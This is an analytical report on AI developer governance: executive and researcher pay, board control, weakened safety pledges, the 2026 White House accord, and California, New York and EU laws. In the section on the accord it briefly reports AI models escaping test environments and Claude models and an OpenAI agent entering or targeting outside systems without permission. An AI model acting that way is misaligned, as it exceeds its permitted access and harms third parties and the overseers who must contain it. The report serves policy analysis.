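Studies disagree about whether pay disclosure raises or lowers executive pay. Brandon Gipper's research, summarised in Chicago Booth's *How More Pay Disclosure Has Pushed Up Executive Compensation*, found that pay rose under American rules introduced in 2006. Babenko, Bennett and Wang (2024), in *Does Enhanced Disclosure Curb CEO Pay?*, found that pay fell when companies began to file their reports electronically. *Does Sensationalism Affect Executive Compensation?* reports a small fall under a rule from 2018.

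| Change in disclosure | What readers gained | Estimated effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic filing, 1993–1996 | Easy access to existing reports | Chief executives: down 7 to 10 percent |
| Pay discussion, 2006 | An explanation of how companies set executive pay | Managers: up 14 percent |
| Pay ratio, 2018 | A comparison with the median employee | Chief executives: down 3 percent relative to finance chiefs |

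Companies adopted the 2006 rules at different times because their financial years ended in different months, so Gipper could compare early adopters with companies that had not yet changed. More than half of the 14 percent pay increase came as cash, worth about $60,000 for the average manager. Managers with less than four years in an executive post were among those who gained most. Gipper argues that pay rose because headhunters could use the disclosures to decide whom to approach, and executives could cite them when asking for a raise.

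A later version of Gipper's study put the increase for chief executives at 11 percent, according to Babenko and colleagues. New rules for reporting share-based pay took effect around the same time and could account for part of the rise in total pay, but they can't easily explain the increase in cash pay.

Electronic filing is a cleaner test of how much access matters, because companies did not have to report anything new. Before 1993, anyone who wanted to read a company's filings had to pay a commercial service or visit one of three public reference rooms, where files often went missing. Regulators then moved companies to the electronic system in ten waves. Babenko and colleagues found that newspapers wrote more about executive pay at companies that had moved, and did so in greater detail and more negatively. Pay fell by 17 to 20 percent for the best-paid quarter of chief executives and not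 at all for the worst-paid quarter. It also did not change for most other executives, whom newspapers rarely wrote about.

The first companies to move were larger and paid more than the rest, which could have distorted the comparison, but the result held when the researchers left them out. A 1993 tax change also discouraged high salaries, but the fall came from share-based pay, not salaries.

Shareholders did not clearly benefit. Chief executives' pay became less dependent on results, and company value fell most clearly where this weakened their incentives most. The share of chief executives leaving each year also rose by about 4 to 5 percentage points from an average of 10 percent, mostly because more left voluntarily. Hermalin and Weisbach's theory predicts such departures when public pressure stops companies from paying managers more to make up for the extra scrutiny.

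The 2018 rule required companies to publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to that of the median employee. Chief executives' pay was already public, so the ratio mainly gave journalists a striking number. The fuel-card company Fleetcor, for example, reported a ratio of 1,517 to 1. To separate the rule's effect from general trends, *Does Sensationalism Affect Executive Compensation?* compares chief executives with the chief financial officers of the same companies. Chief executives' pay fell by about $200,000 on average relative to chief financial officers' pay, and its sensitivity to the share price fell by 7 to 12 percent. The effects were strongest at large companies and those with more media coverage.

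This estimate is less reliable than Gipper's. A company that held down its chief executive's pay might also hold down or raise the finance chief's, which would distort the comparison. According to Babenko and colleagues, the version that Chang, Dambra and co-authors published in 2023 found no change in total pay. But evidence from local government supports the idea that public anger can lower pay. Alexandre Mas found that city managers' pay fell by 8 percent after cities had to disclose it.

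These studies suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on who uses the information. Pay tends to rise when recruiters and managers learn what others earn, and it can fall when newspapers and voters do. A rule that made AI companies publish what they pay leading researchers would help rivals trying to hire them, so it could easily raise pay. The electronic filing results are more relevant to publishing safety information. They suggest that a report in a standard, searchable form may influence a company more than the same report in an obscure place, but mainly on matters that interest the press.

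### Risk officers and shareholder power in banks

Banks offer the closest parallel to a developer whose mistakes harm outsiders, since a bank's failure can hurt depositors, other banks and taxpayers. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). The score took into account whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

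Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during the crisis, and their stocks lost less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits in the next.

The main objection is that the banks chose their own risk management. A bank with cautious owners might appoint a powerful risk officer and also make safer loans, even if the officer had little influence on those loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for such differences, but a study of voluntary choices can't show what would happen if a law forced a reluctant bank to appoint someone. It would also be easier for a law to require a risk officer and a committee than to give the officer the standing that the score also measures.

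Deniz Anginer, Asli Demirguc-Kunt, Harry Huizinga and Kebin Ma seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Corporate Governance of Banks and Financial Stability* (2018). They found that banks with more shareholder-friendly governance were riskier, both individually and to the financial system as a whole. The relationship was stronger for large banks and in countries with generous government support for failing banks. The researchers interpret this as shareholders shifting risk to taxpayers.

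A bank's shareholders can gain from a gamble that loses money overall. Suppose they have $5 million at stake and the bank can take a risk with equal chances of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. The gamble loses $5 million on average. But the shareholders can lose only their $5 million, so they gain $2.5 million on average, while taxpayers who cover the rest lose $7.5 million. A board that served shareholders perfectly would therefore take the gamble.

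Anginer and colleagues also compared banks with other kinds of company and looked at how bank risk changed around a reform of governance rules. Both checks supported their conclusion, although measures of shareholder-friendly governance are imprecise. The two bank studies are compatible because one measures the power of people whose job is to limit risk, and the other measures the power of owners who may want more of it.

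AI developers don't have deposit insurance, but their shareholders, like those of banks, can lose no more than they invested. Making boards more answerable to owners who want speed could therefore raise the risk to everyone else. The banking evidence gives more support to requiring a senior safety officer with real influence over releases. But that evidence concerns risks that also threatened the banks' own profits. A safety officer would have a harder time opposing a model that was dangerous to outsiders but profitable for Alder.

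### Laws that make companies plan their own safety

Some laws require companies to write a plan for controlling a danger but leave the content largely to them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), using cases from food safety, industrial safety and pollution. A food company, for example, must identify where contamination could occur in its process and decide how to monitor those points. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the approach suits industries in which companies differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring the results they care about.

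Both conditions hold for frontier AI, where developers use different methods and no regulator can measure the probability of a catastrophe. Coglianese and Lazer also note that regulating management is difficult because regulators have to be involved at several stages of a company's work and nobody can say exactly what counts as good management. A company that sees little private benefit in safety may write a plan that satisfies the law without changing its practices.

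In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tested the effect of laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Fourteen American states had such laws in the 1990s, and most did not force factories to carry out their plans. Using data on about 31,000 factories, Bennear found that those under the laws cut their toxic releases by nearly 30 percent more than others and were more likely to change production methods to prevent pollution.

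This is some of the best evidence that a rule about internal management can reduce harm to outsiders, though factories reported their own releases and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. The effect also seemed to last only about six years. One likely reason is that factories found cheap improvements when they made their first plans, such as recovering a solvent they had been paying to replace, and had fewer left to find in later plans.

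A safety plan needs enforcement when safety conflicts with profit. Nili cites Nathan Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* (2023), which found that in more than a third of the cases examined, companies did better financially by violating the Clean Air Act and paying the fine than by complying. A fine for departing from a safety plan would have the same weakness if an early release were worth more to the developer than the fine.

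The factories Bennear studied could also measure their releases every year and see whether a plan was working, which AI developers often can't do. Developers can track frequent failures, such as leaked customer data or users who get past a model's safeguards, and a planning law could plausibly reduce those. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they would have to rely on test results and near misses. A planning law would help against such a catastrophe only if those indicated the danger well and someone outside the company could check them.

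## How AI developers pay and govern themselves under competition

The pay models assume that companies compete for scarce talent, and AI developers clearly do. In July 2025, Meta began recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others for a new laboratory. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years.

### Offers, salaries and moves

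The highest pay figures come from press reports about offers, and companies dispute some of them. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a Meta package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to another start-up founder. Meta also reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed such offers, but that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

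Ordinary employees' pay is better documented. Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of OpenAI's financial records, which found that about 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025. That was 34 times the average at similar technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI also gave some staff retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees receive their shares sooner.

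Weak governance at rivals probably explains little of what AI companies pay researchers. Acharya and colleagues (2011) estimated its effect on chief executives' pay at 2.5 percent. The same percentage of OpenAI's stock awards, which total about $6 billion, would be $150 million a year, easily enough to pay for an audit team. But the estimate was fragile, and companies seem to pay researchers mainly for what they know.

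华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes what top AI researchers know as a "recipe" that covers model size, the mix of data and the tricks that make training work. One headhunter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead a large training effort. A company that hires one of them gains a recipe and may catch up with a rival. Some candidates start explaining their team's methods in the job interview. 宁明亮Seerning argues that employers therefore base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. If so, a rule that made being ahead less valuable would probably reduce these offers more than better auditing at rival companies would.

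High pay hasn't stopped researchers from leaving. By one count that 宁明亮Seerning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, but that is weaker evidence of turnover because Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150 percent. If that growth took a year, at least three in five researchers would have been new even if nobody had left. At Meta, someone who approved a shortcut could easily have left before its consequences appeared. Meta also compensated recruits for shares they gave up by leaving their old employers, which weakens deferred pay as a deterrent.

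US filings for foreign recruits list OpenAI's pay by job title. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* gives base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists and $310,000 to $325,000 for security engineers. The filings can't show whether OpenAI pays people less for working on safety than for making models more capable, because a research scientist may do either and the filings leave out shares, which make up most of the pay.

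Competition for researchers also affects people outside the companies. Sanders and Schneier cite a model, estimated from nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited academics about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than those ten years in with average citations. Universities lose independent critics, and regulators and outside auditors, who need some of the same skills, must pay more or accept less expertise. Unlike the governance externality, this harm falls on the public, and no rule about a developer's own board would remove it.

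Researchers care about more than pay. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which companies filled jobs that allowed publication at salaries about 20 percent below those of comparable jobs that prohibited it. This supports the earlier concern that companies under a pay cap would compete by offering freedom to publish and similar perks, although it doesn't show whether the best researchers value that freedom more than others.

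### Executive pay and unvested shares

Anthropic paid its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about $18 million in 2025, most of it in shares and options. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company promised him 1.7 million shares that June, which he receives in instalments and only once its stock-market listing takes effect. Those shares were worth about $30 million at the end of 2025 and would be worth $143 million at the November 2026 listing price. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* reports that later awards also have conditions tied to staying and to the listing. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, has promised Elon Musk extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. None of the reported conditions at either company concerns AI safety.

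A safety bonus within annual pay might make little difference. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Even after giving away the 80 percent of their wealth that they have pledged to charity, each would have shares worth about $4.3 billion on average. A 1 percent change in the share price would then be worth $43 million to each of them, more than twice Amodei's pay for 2025. To have any force, a safety condition would have to apply to the founders' shares or votes.

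For other staff, unvested shares (shares they have been promised but don't yet own) make it expensive to resign and risky to object. Suppose an engineer at Alder expects to receive $1.5 million in shares over the next year and thinks the March release is unsafe. If she resigns, or if Alder dismisses her for objecting, she loses all of it. If her objection delays the release and the delay lowers the share price by 5 percent, she and every colleague with the same award lose $75,000 each. Faster vesting reduces what she loses by leaving, but she still loses money when the share price falls unless she has sold her shares.

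Many of Anthropic's employees still can't sell most of their shares. When the company listed on November 19, 2026, it barred most holders from selling for up to 180 days but let employees other than founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Competition for staff can also help someone who objects. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned with the complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. A rival that replaces forfeited shares makes this kind of protest cheaper. But the rival gains a critic whom the first company loses, and a compliance officer with no public reputation may not have such offers. Some companies also restrict what staff can say. Reviewers for the Future of Life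 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite a reasonable written policy on whistleblowing. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.)

### Who can overrule management

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, but five days later they reinstated him under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that two of the directors who had dismissed him then resigned. The episode shows that a board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. It doesn't show that the staff's shares decided the outcome, because staff may have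 had other reasons to want him back.

OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. A separate non-profit controls it. This structure depends on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask to change the agreement if the structure lowered its share price in a stock market listing, which it is reportedly considering for 2027. This is speculation, but the agreement would face the most pressure at a listing. OpenAI's leaders can also override its Safety Advisory Group, a power that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute recommended ending.

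Musk's control of SpaceX is much more complete. According to the company's *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, he can elect a majority of the board through his Class B shares as long as he holds most of that class's votes. Each Class B share carries ten votes. Wang and Binnie (2026) report in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chair. He owns about 94 percent of the class. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told them that this was uncommon, because the board usually decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, even at companies with a controlling founder.

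Most SpaceX shareholders can't easily go to court either. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* describes a rule that blocks suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3 percent of the stock. SpaceX listed at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, so a 3 percent stake would cost about $53 billion.

Google and Facebook (now Meta) also gave their founders super-voting shares before listing, but their shareholders could sue in Delaware. Wang and Binnie add that Mark Zuckerberg's share of Facebook's votes grew as other early holders sold. Neither arrangement gives a safety team its own authority. At Google DeepMind, the institute's reviewers couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

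Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The seven co-founders vote as a bloc through a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that lets it choose directors. The Tech Portal counts four of the seven board seats as the trust's, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust fills only three directly and the founders' votes decide another three. According to that article, the trust nominates the seventh director but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

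Anthropic's seventh board seat matters most when the trust and the founders disagree. If it were empty and the other six directors split evenly, the board could not overrule management. The trust depends on directors to act because it can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as also allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

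Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, made up of the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' special share lapses only after the voting group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days and another 450 days have passed.

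### What investors asked for

In Acharya and Volpin's model, a company that needs outside capital may have to accept stricter governance. Neither of the two large AI listings of 2026 followed that pattern. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, even though the overseers of several funds had objected that its planned share structure would give Musk 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November at a price above its original range, and its shares opened 34 percent above that price.

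The model allows for exceptions when investors expect large profits, and buyers who expected Anthropic's shares to rise had little reason to insist on more votes. Funds that track stock indexes could hardly have refused to buy, whatever they thought of the board, and one analytics firm estimated that they would buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year. Anthropic also wasn't short of money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed within 12 months on its contracts for computing and other purchases.

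Investors may have more influence later, since those contracts total about $895 billion. Amodei has said that Anthropic would like to borrow at some point. Lenders gain nothing beyond their interest when a company succeeds spectacularly, so they tend to prefer more caution than shareholders do. But they would be cautious only about failures that left Anthropic unable to pay its debts. Zvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would do equally badly in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

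Whether listing weakened Anthropic's governance depends on what governance is for. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's original plan, which let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* presents the founders' voting vehicle as newly created for the listing. An economist who wants owners to monitor managers would consider this vehicle weaker governance, since the founders are managers and own only a tenth of the company. For someone who fears that shareholders will demand faster development, it could be a useful barrier, provided the founders want to go slower.

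Outside shareholders sometimes want more caution than a founder does. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Its founder's control protected management from those activists. Such control might also protect a founder who wanted to delay a profitable model, but in both cases the outcome depends on the founder's judgement.

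Listing made more information public. Anthropic had to publish its executives' pay, its voting rules and about 94 pages of risks. These included a warning that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, but investors still bought the shares.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Several developers once promised to pause if their models approached specified levels of danger. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such pledges. Some of the companies now make their promises depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called on Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments.

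In Zvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever other developers do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what managers believe, because companies list every plausible risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, a company that expected to slow down alone would have had to warn investors about it.

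A pledge that depends on what rivals do can be reasonable. Suppose Alder and Birch each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival has already released one. If they are the only developers and both keep their word, neither releases. But if each may release once it believes a rival is about to, a false rumour could free both from their promises. A third developer, Cedar, which had promised nothing, could also free both by releasing a dangerous model. The least careful developer would then set the industry's standard. The reviewers found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

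The timing of these changes has other possible explanations. A promise to pause is easy to make while models are far from the danger level, but keeping it means giving up revenue once a profitable model reaches that level, so even a monopolist might break it then. Companies may also have learned that their original thresholds were badly chosen. In either case, rivals are a convenient excuse, since blaming them sounds better than admitting a need for revenue. Published policies establish only that companies cite competition. To show that competition caused a change, a researcher would need to compare developers that were equally close to a threshold but faced different pressure from rivals, or to see what managers wrote to each other before the decision.

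Even if competition caused the changes, the old pledges may not have been the right ones. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction in catastrophe risk that a common rule would bring, and it gives up its chance of leading the market. A company could reasonably refuse to slow down alone and still support a rule for everyone. So when a company drops a unilateral pledge, that doesn't prove its governance has fallen below the level best for society, but outsiders can no longer rely on the promise.

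Practices spread between developers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces parts of Anthropic's share structure to Meta and SpaceX. Wang and Binnie call such structures standard among founder-led technology companies. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models. Five American developers also published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The companies had the same potential military customer and faced the same legal deadlines, so copying isn't the only possible explanation.

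### Independent ratings

The institute's index is the newest broad comparison of developers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using published material and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where a B is worth 3.

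The table shows the five American developers' grades in the areas closest to internal governance, taken from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
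| xAI | F | D | D | F |

Anthropic received a B for governance but a D+ for existential safety (plans for keeping very capable AI under control), which suggests that a company can have comparatively good procedures without a convincing answer to the largest danger. The governance grade predates Anthropic's listing and the founders' new voting share.

Competition alone can't explain the differences between companies, since all five compete for much the same staff and customers. Meta has risen from sixth to fourth since the previous index, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Both companies' founders have firm voting control, so founder control doesn't explain the difference either. Managers evidently have some freedom to choose better practices while competing, although a change in rank may partly reflect changes in what companies disclose.

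Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises doubts about the grades. The institute has long argued for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Four companies, including xAI, didn't answer the survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing answers. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models for customers to adapt and control. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

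Two of the index's main criticisms, the lack of independent audits and unclear authority over decisions, match what Stelling and colleagues found using different criteria. It is therefore fairly certain that the documents have these gaps, but both projects relied heavily on what companies chose to publish, and neither could compare accident rates under strong and weak governance. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues also says there is limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work. Most companies with good controls wanted them, as did the banks with powerful risk officers, so their record can't show how a law would affect a reluctant developer.

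## Governance laws and pledges for AI developers

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act is also binding, and developers can follow a voluntary code to comply with it. Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Only the laws can bind a developer that prefers weak controls, and they let the developer choose most of its controls.

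### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company agrees to four layers of checks:

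1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
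4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The mention of hacking followed a series of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models escaped their environments during tests. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that targeted an Australian government website. Nobody at these companies wanted such failures, so better controls could have benefited both owners and the public.

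Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the head of the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies that signed met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed on.

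| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

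The companies set no date for finishing an audit. A board committee that meets a month after the company hires its auditor will probably review plans rather than findings. The companies also only "will aim" to hold that meeting, according to White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. According to the National Law Review, the accord has no supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also provides no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore write its own minimum standards and choose who judges them.

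The accord may change little at the companies with the most developed policies. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that it adds little to existing commitments, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Any effect should be easier to see at xAI, which received an F for governance in the Future of Life Institute's index.

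The pledge's timing fits Suijs and Wielhouwer's finding that firms threatened with regulation do just enough to deter it. The companies signed five weeks before the midterm elections, when more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. However, the text leaves room for legislation with the line "it may make sense to codify these steps".

Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race. A separate promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards might eventually have more effect on speed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for developers to "pace the frontier" together but believes they would need a narrow exemption from competition law. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise to meet could serve as that exemption. This seems optimistic, because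 the accord has no legal force and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

An executive order from June 2026 comes closer to a speed rule. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (KIOS, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly bars its use to create a compulsory licence.

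### What California requires

SB 53 covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

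California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including the danger levels at which the developer will act, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models and its "internal governance practices". Each developer decides what those practices are, and the law doesn't require a board committee, an audit team or a safety officer.

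This makes a voluntary promise binding, but only until the company changes it. Suppose Alder's framework calls for six weeks of testing before any release. On March 1 Alder shortens this to one week, and on March 15 it releases its model. It has until March 31 to publish the new framework and justify the change. SB 53 gives outsiders the record of changes and reasons that Stelling and colleagues found missing, but it doesn't hold Alder to its earlier promise. It also lets a developer write a promise that lapses as soon as a rival releases a dangerous model.

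The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Alder's head of safety feared that the new model could help an amateur break into computer networks. If the amateur directs the attack, it probably falls outside the definition however much damage it does, so Alder's framework need not cover it.

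Incident reporting has a similar gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. If a model broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, the incident would normally count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic may therefore not have had to report the break-ins it disclosed before the accord. Governor Gavin Newsom has since asked experts whether to extend reporting to other losses of control, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

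SB 53 comes closest to a true governance floor in its protection of staff. Frontier developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except any accused in it.

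If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court to block the dismissal while the case continues. Such an order could matter a great deal to someone about to lose $1.5 million in unvested shares, though it wouldn't protect her from a fall in the share price.

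SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer at Alder who thought the March release was unsafe would have to rely on an older California law, which protects reports of legal violations, but a reckless release may not violate any law. SB 53 also adds no protection for someone who goes to a journalist.

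Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about 18 hours. If an early release brought Alder an extra $6 million, a single fine wouldn't deter it. But the state could claim several violations, and bad publicity might cost Alder more than the fine.

### New York and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's law, including both size thresholds. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers need a similar framework but must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. They must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. Fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York, unlike California,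 added no protection for staff who report problems.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but it doesn't make anyone wait for a safety review, because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and people whom officials can contact. According to Davis Polk, failing to file can cost $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges. The law also lets the Department of Financial Services write further rules, which could matter more in time.

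The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, or by another method. Meta declined to sign the Code that month but is still subject to the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

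The chapter covers internal governance more fully than either state law. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level, from the board down, and to give the responsible people enough staff, money and computing power. Somebody must assure the board or another independent body that the process works, though the company doesn't need an internal audit team. The chapter also calls for a healthy risk culture, in which incentives discourage excessive risk-taking and managers don't retaliate against staff who report concerns. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries where that helps control the risk.

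The required level of care can also rise over time. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories agree that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. If Birch develops a better test for dangerous behaviour, Alder may have to match it. This spreads good practice without new legislation, but it could discourage Birch from inventing a costly test that it would then have to keep using.

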